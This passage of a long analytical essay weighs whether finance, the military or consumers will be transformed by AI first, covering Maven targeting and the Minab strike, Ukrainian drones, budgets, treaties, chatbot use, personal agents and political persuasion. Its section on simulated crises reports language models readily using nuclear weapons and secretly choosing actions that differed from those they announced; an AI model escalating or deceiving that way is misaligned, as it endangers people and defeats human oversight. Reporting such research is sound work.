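Wealth would probably become more concentrated. In the British survey, the ten respondents with the most AI accounted for 62% of the systems that firms rated as highly important, so use is already concentrated within that sample. We can only infer that the profits would go to the same firms. The eightfold gain from a doubled edge suggests that a small lead could bring very large rewards, and the best trading firms are often private, so the money would go to a few owners and employees. Copying by rivals and market impact work against this concentration, and both get stronger as a firm grows.

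Trading profits are also small compared with the world economy. Jane Street's trading revenue of $39.6 billion last year was about 0.03% of world output. Ten firms of that size would take in about 0.3%, and much of that would be money other investors lost rather than new wealth. More accurate prices could help good companies raise money, but economists have found this benefit hard to measure. If finance changes first, the change will probably be narrowly transformative unless the profits pay for something bigger.

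The effects on financial centres are uncertain. High-frequency trading firms need computers close to the exchanges, which favours places like New Jersey and Chicago. Research can run wherever electricity and chips are available, so some of London's or New York's work could move to places with more data centres. In the British survey, 79% of the relationships firms reported with cloud and computing providers were with the three largest. If most of those three are American, as seems likely, the United States could gain more influence over foreign finance than its trading firms would give it.

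That influence could extend to sanctions. The United States can already exclude a foreign bank from dollar payments, and it might also cut off its access to the best models or the chips that run them. Targets of sanctions could use AI to hide transactions, while banks could use it to find them, and it isn't clear who would gain more. Better trading by itself does little to change who controls the dollar, but skilled speculators can sometimes defeat a government's policy, as they did in 1992 when they forced Britain to stop supporting the pound. AI might make such attacks quicker and easier to co-ordinate, and small countries with fixed exchange rates would be most vulnerable.

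There is a little evidence on public trust. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that 80% of 18- to 40-year-olds with little investing experience have turned to AI for help with their investments. Only 40% of consumers realise that they have no recourse if they act on a general-purpose chatbot's advice and it turns out badly. Many people could therefore be angry as well as poorer after a crash that involved AI. Collusion between AI traders could damage trust more slowly. In Dou and colleagues' simulation, some of the losers resemble ordinary savers and pension funds. If people came to believe that AI traders were quietly taking their money, they might invest less, though nobody has tested this.

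Automation cut Goldman Sachs's US share-trading desk in New York from about 600 traders in 2000 to two by 2017, while the bank hired engineers to run the systems that replaced them. Similar cuts in research and portfolio management are plausible if agents become reliable. Goldstein expects human traders to stay in the market because they have sources of information that algorithms lack, though that advantage may shrink as AI systems learn to make calls and attend meetings. The American securities and investment industry employs about a million people, less than 1% of the country's workers. Even severe job losses in finance would therefore barely change national unemployment, but they would hurt New York and London much more.

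## Work through the case where the military comes first

The military came last in the readiness table, mostly because armies can rarely test AI in realistic conditions and mistakes in combat kill people. But satellite navigation and small drones changed the military before any other sector, and an army that is losing will take risks it would refuse in peacetime. AI is also much closer to changing some kinds of military work than others.

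### Four military uses

In intelligence and targeting, AI sorts through more images and signals than analysts could review. The main American system is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir built under a $1.3 billion contract. It puts satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals on one screen, then classifies targets, recommends weapons and drafts strike plans, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). But it identifies objects correctly only about 60% of the time, and it depends on the accuracy of the military's records.

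An autonomous weapon selects a target and attacks it without anyone approving the strike. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) notes that many military drones don't meet this definition, because a person still chooses the target, and that some autonomous weapons use no AI. AI lets a weapon continue its attack after jamming cuts the link to its operator. The laws of war are a serious obstacle, because an attacker must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take precautions to protect them. Testing is another obstacle. The Pentagon's Replicator programme, meant to field large numbers of cheap drones, struggled to meet its goals and had a string of test failures (DroneXL, 2026).

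In cyber operations, AI can find flaws in software. The cryptographic weaknesses announced in December 2026 suggest it can also find flaws in the mathematics that protects communications. Code is cheap to test and quick to send, so communications and procurement matter less here. But an attacker rarely has an exact copy of the target's network to practise on, and an attack may spread to civilians. In 2017 the NotPetya attack on Ukraine also crippled the Danish shipping company Maersk.

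In logistics, AI can predict which parts will fail and how much ammunition a unit will need. Under the overlap rule, logistics counts as military only when it supplies units in combat. Those units' needs are also the hardest to predict, because a unit that stays off the radio to avoid detection can't report what it has left.

Slow purchasing affects all four uses. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) reports that lawmakers worry the Pentagon has not used the flexible buying powers Congress gave it. Intelligence and cyber work will probably change first, since both are mostly software and a person can usually check the result before acting on it.

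### Why states might field unreliable systems

Military competition can push a government to use a system it doesn't trust. Suppose states A and B each have an autonomous weapon that sometimes fails, and each can either keep testing it or field it now. A state that fields its weapon expects to lose 3 from accidents. If only one state fields, it gains an advantage worth 2 and its rival loses 6, because each state cares more about avoiding defeat than about winning. If both field, neither gains an advantage and both expect the accident losses. In each cell of the table, A's payoff comes first.

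| | B keeps testing | B fields now |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps testing | 0, 0 | −6, −1 |
| A fields now | −1, −6 | −3, −3 |

Neither state wants to field first, since −1 is worse than 0. But if A expects B to field, A is better off fielding too, because −3 is better than −6. Let q be the probability A assigns to B fielding. Then A expects −6q from testing and −1 − 2q from fielding, so it fields when q is above 25%. Moderate fear of each other can therefore lead both states to field and end up at −3, even though both preferred to keep testing. In the threshold rule, this fear raises the expected loss from waiting.

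Verification can change the outcome. If inspections give each state a 50% chance of noticing the other's move in time to match it, fielding alone is worth −2 on average, and holding back while the other state fields is worth −4.5. A now fields only if q is above about 57%. If the inspections always work, A never gains by fielding.

A slower rival helps in a different way. If A knows that B can't field anything for two years, A can use the time for testing. Suppose testing cuts A's loss from accidents from 3 to 1. Fielding then becomes A's best choice whatever B does, but its system is more reliable. B is worse off because it now has to choose between −6 and fielding its own untested system for −3, so A's caution can lead B to skip testing. Governments also misjudge their rivals' speed. In the late 1950s, many Americans feared a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union when the United States was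 actually ahead.

These numbers are illustrative, and the result depends on them. If going first were worth 5 instead of 2, each state would field its system even if it were sure the other would wait. Mutual testing would then be stable only if inspections had more than a 40% chance of working in time.

AI is also much harder to inspect than missiles. A drone that needs a pilot today may not need one after a software update, and it will look the same. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that nobody can currently verify whether an advanced model's decisions would lead to catastrophic escalation.

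Some of the Pentagon's behaviour fits the game. Its latest budget request would cut the office that tests weapons in realistic conditions by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). A speaker quoted in The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* said the department was combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions faster than its own directive on such weapons had anticipated. This is weak evidence about motives, though, since overconfidence in the technology could lead to the same behaviour.

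### Maven and the war on Iran

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026 is the most important case so far. Military Times reports that Maven generated hundreds of strike coordinates on the first day and helped American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

That is one target every 86 seconds, but the pace alone doesn't prove that the checks were careless. If each target needed half an hour of review, about 21 people working around the clock could have managed it, and planners had chosen many of the targets long before.

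On the first day, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. UN and Iranian officials say it killed at least 168 people, more than 100 of them under 12. The school was less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base and had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall separated them sometime between 2013 and 2016.

The Pentagon investigated the strike but had not released its findings by late November. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, relying mainly on a Bloomberg report, says officials familiar with the inquiry described a chain of failures. The military's main targeting database still listed the site as a Guard facility. An analyst had noticed changes there as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to that database. The officials also blamed compressed timelines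 and heavy reliance on AI.

Former military officials put the blame more firmly on people. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports their view that the base was probably on a target list that American officials had compiled over decades. The military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, not known, fixed ones like this base. The officials think AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since comparing old and new satellite images, or even searching the internet, could have revealed the school.

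Outlook India reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. The US commander in the region, Admiral Brad Cooper, says humans made the final decisions about what to attack. Anthropic's model Claude was part of Maven and ranked targets by importance, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters in June that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike.

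These accounts mostly fit together. People made the original mistake, and a faster process left less time to catch it. Suppose one target record in 500 is badly out of date. A campaign of 1,000 strikes would then start with about two wrong places on its target list, whether it was planned to last a day or a month. Over a month, though, planners might learn from the first mistake in time to prevent the second.

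The public still doesn't know whether Maven recommended the school as a target, how long anyone spent reviewing it, or whether anyone asked for the computer comparison of satellite images that can follow when a reviewer notices something odd. Without those facts, nobody can say how much AI contributed to the deaths, so the case is poor evidence that AI targeting is either reckless or safe.

### Drones in Ukraine

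Ukraine provides better evidence of a lasting change in how wars are fought. Drones cause an estimated 70% of Russian casualties, according to The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026). That probably meets the standard for narrow transformation, but the change comes mainly from cheap drones, many of which have human pilots. Public information often doesn't establish how much a person was involved in a particular attack, according to A News.

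The people who build these systems acknowledge AI's limits. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged.

Even so, a guidance system that often fails can be worth having when jamming is common. Suppose jamming cuts the pilot's link on 60 of every 100 flights, and the pilot hits the target on half of the other 40. Without AI, that is 20 hits. If AI takes over on the 60 jammed flights and hits the target on 30% of them, it adds 18 hits. The hit rate nearly doubles, even though the AI hits the target less often than the pilot does. The same system could be indefensible in a city, where its misses might kill civilians.

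US Secretary of War Pete Hegseth says the lesson from Ukraine is to build a system that adapts quickly, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*. In September he proposed a new autonomous warfare command to do this. The Pentagon plans to have it running by next October, but Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* describes its support in Congress as doubtful.

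### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers also test how language models would handle a crisis. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues ran simulations with five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, and found that all five tended to escalate and that most of them sometimes chose violent or nuclear actions. Those models are now obsolete, but two studies from 2026 used much newer ones.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intended action and secretly chose an actual one, which could differ from the announced one. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program simulated an accident by replacing a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and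 told only that model.

The models used nuclear weapons readily. Each model appeared 14 times, counting both sides of the games it played against itself. Claude used battlefield nuclear weapons in 86% of its appearances, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Deadlines raised GPT-5.2's rate from 17% to 100%. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent backed down only 25% of the time.

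All-out nuclear war was rare, happening once for Gemini and twice for GPT-5.2. Both of GPT-5.2's cases were accidents added by the program, after the model had chosen something less extreme but still very aggressive.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found much more restraint. The researchers wrote 151 scenarios and asked eight models to choose from a short list of options, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, but chose nuclear threats 8% to 22% of the time.

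Part of the gap arises because Payne's rates are per game, while the benchmark's are per answer. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, and a model with a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them in about 28% of games. Payne's rates are still more than twice that, even for GPT-5.2, which was in both studies. The most likely explanation for the rest is that Payne's models faced an opponent and could lose, while those in the benchmark answered one question at a time.

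The answers were also unstable. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and in the escalation scenarios all five answers agreed for only 43% of prompts. For 24%, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. The models chose nuclear options 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, though real differences in strategy might justify some of that gap.

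Other details of the prompt matter too. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) found that legal and moral framing strongly reduced escalation in a simulated dispute over Greenland. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) did get stable results across several models, but only within one experimental design.

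The obvious objection is that a simulation prompt lacks the facilities, equipment, communications, procedures and people that the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* describes as part of real nuclear command. Jensen and colleagues agree that their test doesn't approximate real use, because it leaves out options such as consulting allies or asking for more information. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have also said that humans will stay in control of nuclear decisions.

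The objection holds for launch decisions but is less convincing for advice, because a staff officer could already ask a model to draft options for a commander. An officer who asks only once wouldn't know that the model might have answered differently a minute later. Asking the same question several times would take little effort and would reveal this, but it wouldn't show which answer was best.

### What governments spend

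The Pentagon wants to spend far more on AI and autonomy. In its *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), the Department of War requests $102.5 billion for them, or about 7% of its total request. Drones and defences against them account for $53.6 billion, and government-owned AI computing for $46 billion. Another $2.4 billion is for classified "AI-enabled deterrence", and $500 million is for projects that include cyber operations and intelligence reporting. Much of the drone money would buy vehicles, interceptors and training, so calling the whole amount AI spending would be misleading.

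The Pentagon's budget request would increase funding for one office, the Defense Autonomous Working Group, from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion, or about 240 times as much, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026).

It probably won't get nearly that much. The $102.5 billion is part of a $350 billion package that needs separate legislation, and Defense Daily reports that the legislation seems to have reached a dead end. The Senate's regular spending bill has just $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. The Pentagon can also take a long time to use the money Congress does approve. The Senate Appropriations Committee complains in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that the Pentagon had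 committed only half of an earlier one-time package almost a year after it passed.

China doesn't publish a figure for military AI. Its official defence budget for 2025 was roughly $250 billion, but that isn't divided by technology, and outside estimates of the true total are higher. European governments don't publish a combined figure either. The European Defence Fund, which pays for joint research, has about €1 billion a year for all technologies. The United States, China and Europe therefore can't be reliably ranked on military AI spending, and comparisons of an American request with a Chinese estimate deserve suspicion.

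### Disputes over permitted uses

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon continued after the August ruling against the department. By October 1, a US appeals court had upheld the company's blacklisting, according to a headline listed beside C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

The timing of the original ban shows how much the military already depended on its supplier. The newsletter skyresearch, in *Did Kenneth Payne's nuclear AI study fuel a credibility crisis for Anthropic?*, dates the ban to February 27. The war with Iran began the next day, while Claude was still part of Maven.

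The government's best argument is that elected officials and the law should decide how a country fights, and that a commander can't accept a supplier withdrawing a system during a war. Anthropic can reply that it knows better than its customers how often its models fail, and that a company is normally free to refuse a sale. Both arguments have some force. If several suppliers sell similar models, the government can buy from one with fewer conditions, so one company's refusal changes little, though a refusal by all the leading developers would matter much more.

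Congress could settle some of this by setting the limits itself. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved draft rules that would require human supervision of autonomous weapons, a way to stop them, and records of how they select targets. The Arms Control Association reports that the draft would also ban AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, but not from helping to choose nuclear targets. These rules are part of the annual defence bill, which Congress had not passed by mid-November.

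### Talks on autonomous weapons

International rules are even further away. In November 2026, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty covering mines, blinding lasers and similar weapons, met in Geneva. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) explains that campaigners wanted a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding agreement. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed.

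Countries at the meeting agreed to two more years of talks and left open whether any rules would be binding. The meeting wasn't a complete failure, since experts had already agreed on what an agreement might contain, and the existing laws of war still apply to autonomous weapons. But the convention works by consensus among 128 countries, so any one of them can block a treaty.

Some observers suggest negotiating outside the convention instead. That approach produced a treaty banning anti-personnel mines in 1997, though the United States, Russia and China never joined. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might discourage their use in many places, but it would do little to change the competition between the states most likely to build them.

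### Aschenbrenner's state-run project

A military lead could also mean that governments take control of AI companies. *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, contains the best-known forecast of this. He expected some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because the US government would not leave superintelligence to a start-up. He predicted that the leading researchers would move to a secure site and that Congress would approve trillions of dollars for chips and power. In his view, the government would not need to nationalise the companies outright and might work with them much as it does with defence contractors.

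Some events since then point in this direction. The government has punished an AI developer for setting limits on military use, and it wants $46 billion for its own AI computing. It also works closely with technology executives. Palmer Luckey, who founded the defence company Anduril, and Elon Musk are leading a Pentagon study of future warfare with Newt Gingrich, a former Speaker of the House.

The forecast has not come true so far. The leading models still come from private companies, which sell them to the public. Anthropic raised money by selling shares to investors, and the government tried to exclude the company rather than absorb it. Congress has not approved the money for computing, let alone trillions.

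The deadline is still one to two years away, so it is too early to call the forecast wrong. It would be fair to count it as correct if, at the end of 2028, the US government decides who may work on the most capable models and runs the sites where developers train most of them. The chance of that is perhaps 10%. Larger military contracts and tighter security rules are much more likely, but counting them would make the forecast too easy to satisfy.

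### Alliances, markets, jobs and public consent

If the military leads, allies will have to decide how much to rely on American software. An ally that plans its operations with an American system has to worry that the US government or the system's maker could restrict its use. Some allies are looking for alternatives. The French company Thales is in advanced talks with NATO countries about AI-powered command software, according to another C4ISRNET headline.

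Deterrence may become less stable, because it works only if rivals know what they are facing. A government can parade its missiles, but showing how its targeting software works may teach rivals how to fool it. Attacks on military networks are also dangerous. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* warns that a state trying to disable its enemy's AI must avoid blinding the enemy so completely that this triggers an automatic nuclear response, like that of the Soviet "dead hand" system.

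Defence markets could change quickly. Smith (2026) reports in *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones* that the Pentagon would consider cutting expensive conventional weapons to protect its drone programmes if the $350 billion package fails. Such cuts would favour companies that make cheap hardware and software over those that make ships and fighter jets. But the Senate Appropriations Committee warns that one-time funding doesn't provide the steady orders manufacturers need before they build factories.

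The armed forces probably won't shrink much at first. The drone request includes $4.3 billion for the people, training and support needed to operate autonomous systems at scale, and each service plans its own section of the new command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*). Similarly, the US Air Force needed well over 100 people to keep one Predator drone in the air around the clock. Jobs would move from cockpits and front lines to maintenance, planning and software. Image analysts may be more at risk, since much of their work is finding objects in pictures.

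Public consent could become a weaker restraint on war. Voters often turn against a war when their own soldiers die, so a government that risks mostly machines may find it easier to start or continue one. Civilian deaths can still cause a reaction, as when 46 Democratic senators and more than 120 House Democrats demanded answers from the Pentagon after Minab. Democrats are about to take control of both chambers of Congress and have promised close oversight of the department, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). But people can't object to a system that is kept secret from them.

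### The case that armies can only follow

The main argument against the military coming first is that it gets its AI from civilians. Maven used a commercial language model, and Hegseth credits cheap computing and commercial manufacturing for the spread of low-cost precision weapons. Ding and Dafoe's work on electricity also suggests that armies benefit from a general-purpose technology only after civilian industry has mastered it. If so, any advance that transforms the military should already have reached businesses.

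Spending figures support this argument. Even if Congress approved the full $46 billion for government-owned computing, that would equal only about 13% of what the world spent on AI computing last year.

A secret military lead is possible but seems unlikely. The Department of War justifies its request by describing its current computing as fragmented clusters bought ad hoc, which is hard to reconcile with a hidden programme far ahead of the commercial laboratories. However, the department has a motive to make its needs sound urgent, and intelligence agencies may have more than the request reveals.

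Armies are unlikely to invent transformative AI, but it could still change them first, as consumer drones did. An army under attack may reorganise around a new model in months, while a business may need years. A long war between major powers is therefore the most likely way for the military to come first. Even then, the transformation might be narrow, with most civilian work continuing much as before.

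## Work through the case where consumers come first

Consumers easily lead on reach, because a person can start using a chatbot in about a minute, while an army may take years to buy a new system. Whether consumers also come first on outcomes depends on how much AI changes what people do with their time, money and attention, and there is much less evidence about that.

### Why people adopt quickly and pay little

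A consumer can start using an AI assistant without anyone's approval, and usually already has the phone, email account and payment card it works with. Most generative AI tools are still free or close to it, according to Stanford HAI, which publishes the annual AI Index. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) shows that weekly users have grown fastest in Africa and Asia since July 2023, though growth rates look high when the starting number is small.

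Mistakes are also less of an obstacle, because the user bears most of the loss from bad advice about a rash or a rental contract. The company can therefore release a product that a hospital or law firm would reject. Lawsuits and bad publicity only partly limit this.

Revenue lags because most users pay nothing. Rivals also give their chatbots away, and somebody who gets $5 of value from one each month won't pay $20 for it. Older online services could serve another free user at almost no cost, but every answer from a large model uses computing power, so growth raises costs immediately. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year.

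### What people use chatbots for

The best evidence comes from OpenAI's records. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) sampled about 1.1 million conversations and had a language model classify one message from each, so that no researcher read them. Messages unrelated to work rose from 238 million a day in June 2024 to 1.9 billion a year later, or from 53% of the total to 73%. Work messages more than tripled over the same period, even though their share fell.

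Nearly 80% of messages asked for practical guidance, information or help with writing, and about 10% asked for tutoring or teaching. Only 1.9% concerned relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4% involved games and role play. A widely quoted ranking by Marc Zao-Sanders put therapy and companionship first, but it relied on online posts collected by hand, and people may be more likely to post about unusual uses.

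Still, 1.9% of 2.6 billion daily messages is about 50 million. The study probably understates how much people use AI for company, because it left out users who said they were under 18 and didn't cover companionship apps. Six of its seven authors worked at OpenAI, which is a possible conflict of interest, though nobody else had access to the data.

The shift towards personal use continued. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reports that the share of ChatGPT use on consumer accounts that was for work fell steadily until December 2025, and OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) found that the balance between work and personal use stayed in line with past trends. Some of the decline may only reflect work moving to business accounts and coding tools, which these figures exclude. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that by August, making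 and analysing images and other media accounted for 7.8% of messages. Outside work, people still mostly asked for information and advice instead of giving ChatGPT a task.

How people use AI also varies with national income. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) found that schoolwork was the leading use in two-thirds of countries. Schoolwork use was more common in poorer countries, and leisure use in richer ones. A consumer-led change might therefore mean tutoring in one country and entertainment in another.

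### From chatbots to personal agents

Unlike a chatbot that suggests a flight, a personal agent can book it. Meta released its agent, Muse, in the United States and Canada on September 8, 2026, and OpenAI followed three weeks later with Dots, agents inside ChatGPT. Engadget's *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* explains that both run on cloud computers and keep working after the user leaves. The agents can send emails and buy things if the user connects the right accounts. On December 2, OpenAI launched Dots in Europe and opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month. Until then, the cheapest individual plan with access had cost $100 a month.

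More than 10 million people had set up Muse by October 21, and about 25% of them used it on any given day, according to KSAT's *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (2026). About 2.5 million daily users is a strong start for six weeks, but very small compared with ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users. Forlini's report doesn't include a user count for Dots.

Asianet Newsable's *Meta’s Muse Hits Over 10M Users Since Launch* reports that shopping is the most common use of Muse, but most consumers aren't shopping this way yet. TechCentral.ie's *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta’s latest AI agent* says people mainly use agents to research products and then decide for themselves what to buy. Breeden described the same pattern in June.

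Some early attempts at agent payments have also disappointed. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026) notes that an OpenAI pilot has ended and that transactions on x402, a system for payments by software, have dropped off. Incentives may have driven the early x402 transactions, rather than real demand.

Cost is another obstacle, but costs could fall quickly. Meta expects to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Sol, one of its newer models, costs about a seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on harder everyday tasks.

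Reliability matters more for an agent than for a chatbot because the agent's mistakes can cost money directly. Suppose a wrong purchase costs $30 to fix, checking a purchase takes 50 cents' worth of the user's time, and 2% of purchases are still wrong after the check. Under the earlier condition for human review, checking is worthwhile if the agent is right less than about 96% of the time. If a mistake costs $3, the threshold drops to 81%. A sensible agent would therefore ask before buying a plane ticket but might not before buying milk. Muse's default setting works somewhat like this, asking permission before some actions and not others.

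### Consent, liability and closed platforms

Approving a single purchase is simple, but an instruction like "refill my fridge", Breeden's example, covers many purchases the user hasn't seen. An agent that makes ten purchases a week and gets 1% of them wrong will make about five wrong purchases a year. Breeden asks how users can securely authorise such purchases, and who pays when one is mistaken or fraudulent.

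In the United States, the user might bear the loss when an AI agent buys the wrong thing. Federal law limits a consumer's liability for unauthorised electronic payments, but the Consumer Bankers Association warns that the limit may not apply if the consumer gave the agent their payment details. The association represents banks, which have an interest in avoiding these losses, but the legal gap seems real. Bank Underground's *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure* (2026) points out that payment systems also rely on the same input always producing the same result. An AI agent may respond differently to the same request, which would make it harder to establish afterwards what the user had authorised.

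Shops can also refuse to deal with agents. Amazon blocked Meta's Muse agent within weeks of its launch, complaining that the agent didn't identify itself and created privacy and security risks, according to Engadget's *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site*. Meta replies that Muse can use passwords and payment details without seeing them. Amazon develops its own agents, so it also has a commercial reason to keep others out.

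A recent court case shows how unsettled the law is. Amazon sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes a shopping agent, under a federal law against unauthorised computer access. On August 4, a federal appeals court lifted an order against Perplexity. As National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* explains, Comet runs on the user's computer and sends screenshots to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions, but only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. The court therefore held that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers.

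Muse might not get the same protection, because its browser runs on a cloud computer instead of the user's own. This is an inference from the court's reasoning, and a court could easily disagree. Retailers can still sue for breach of contract, as Mondaq's *Who's Really At The Keyboard?* (2026) notes, so even Perplexity hasn't won a general right to shop on Amazon.

### What free services are worth

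Someone who would pay up to $25 a month for an assistant but pays $5 gets $20 a month in consumer surplus. If one billion people each gained that much, the total would be $240 billion a year, about 0.2% of world output.

Output statistics would miss nearly all of the benefit to consumers, because gross domestic product counts goods and services mostly at the prices people pay. Measured output can even fall when people become better off. If a free chatbot translates a letter that someone would have paid $40 to have translated, measured output falls by $40. Output statistics also leave out saved time. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) used browsing data to study American households and found that ChatGPT made productive online tasks more efficient, leaving more time for leisure.

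Economists estimate the surplus by asking how much money people would need to give up every chatbot for a month. The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson put the American total at $97 billion in 2024, compared with revenue of roughly $7 billion, in an article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025). *What is Generative AI Worth?* gives later results from the same approach:

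| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average value per user, per month | $98 | $124.50 |
| Median value per user, per month | $3.40 | $11.40 |
| Adult users in the US | 98 million | 115 million |
| Total per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

The invented $20 is a little above the March median and far below the average. A billion people would produce about $137 billion a year at the American median and about $1.5 trillion at the American average. The true figure is probably well below $1.5 trillion, because most of the world's users have lower incomes than Americans.

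The average is much higher than the median because a minority of users gave very high values. In survey results presented by Collis, 56% of users would keep the tools rather than take $1, 42% would turn down $20, and 12% would turn down $400. Joining these points with straight lines and measuring the area underneath gives an average of roughly $98, which matches the published figure. About half of that comes from the range between $150 and $400, where the survey has data only at the two ends. A small change in how a few enthusiasts answered could therefore move the total by tens of billions of dollars.

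*What AI is actually worth*, by the sceptical blogger stevenc81, uses the median instead of the average and gets $16 billion for March 2026. That cuts too much, because the total value is the average multiplied by the number of users, and a few people may really depend on these tools. But the blogger is right that about half of the respondents also use AI for work, which the overlap rule counts as enterprise. Even after a large deduction, consumers probably get more value than they pay for. That surplus is still a small part of what they get from the whole economy, so it doesn't show a transformation by itself.

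### AI music and its small audience

AI can already produce far more culture than people want. In *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026), the streaming service Deezer reports receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. These tracks make up only 1% to 3% of streams, and in 2025 up to 85% of their streams were fraudulent, meaning that somebody faked plays to collect royalties. If 2% of streams are of AI music and 85% of those are fake, real listening to AI music is about 0.3% of all streams.

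Sound quality may not be the main reason. In a survey Deezer commissioned from Ipsos in 2025, 97% of respondents couldn't tell AI tracks from human ones. Deezer also labels AI music and keeps it out of recommendations, so the share could be higher on services that don't. The figures cover only fully generated tracks, not songs that people wrote partly with AI.

Cheap content could still harm audiences by making good work harder to find. In the model in *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (2026), each extra piece of AI content makes searching slightly worse for everyone. If that effect is strong enough, cheaper AI content lowers total welfare even though prices fall. The result is theoretical, and the strength of the effect is unknown. Deezer is trying to reduce the effect with labels and filters.

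### Persuasion and elections

Chatbots can change political views in experiments. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–AI Dialogues*, Lin and colleagues (2025) had about 2,300 Americans talk to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, while the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, the shifts were about 10 points.

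*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested what makes chatbots persuasive, using almost 77,000 British participants, 19 models and 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, and better instructions increased it by up to 27%. Tailoring arguments to each person, which many people fear, did little. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

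These effects apply to people who agreed to take part in a study and talked to the chatbot, while voters outside a study can close the app. If a chatbot moves opponents by 3.9 points but only one in 20 of them talks to it, the average shift among opponents is about 0.2 points. A company whose assistant people already use every day would have less trouble getting their attention, though no experiment has tested a popular assistant with a hidden political bias over many months.

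Chatbots can also inform voters. In *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search*, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to research political issues with a chatbot or with ordinary search. Both groups' knowledge increased by about the same amount.

Before the November 2026 midterm elections, 21% of American adults had used AI or planned to use it to learn about a candidate or ballot issue, according to *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), by the polling centre AP-NORC. Actual use may have been lower, since the figure includes people who only planned to use it.

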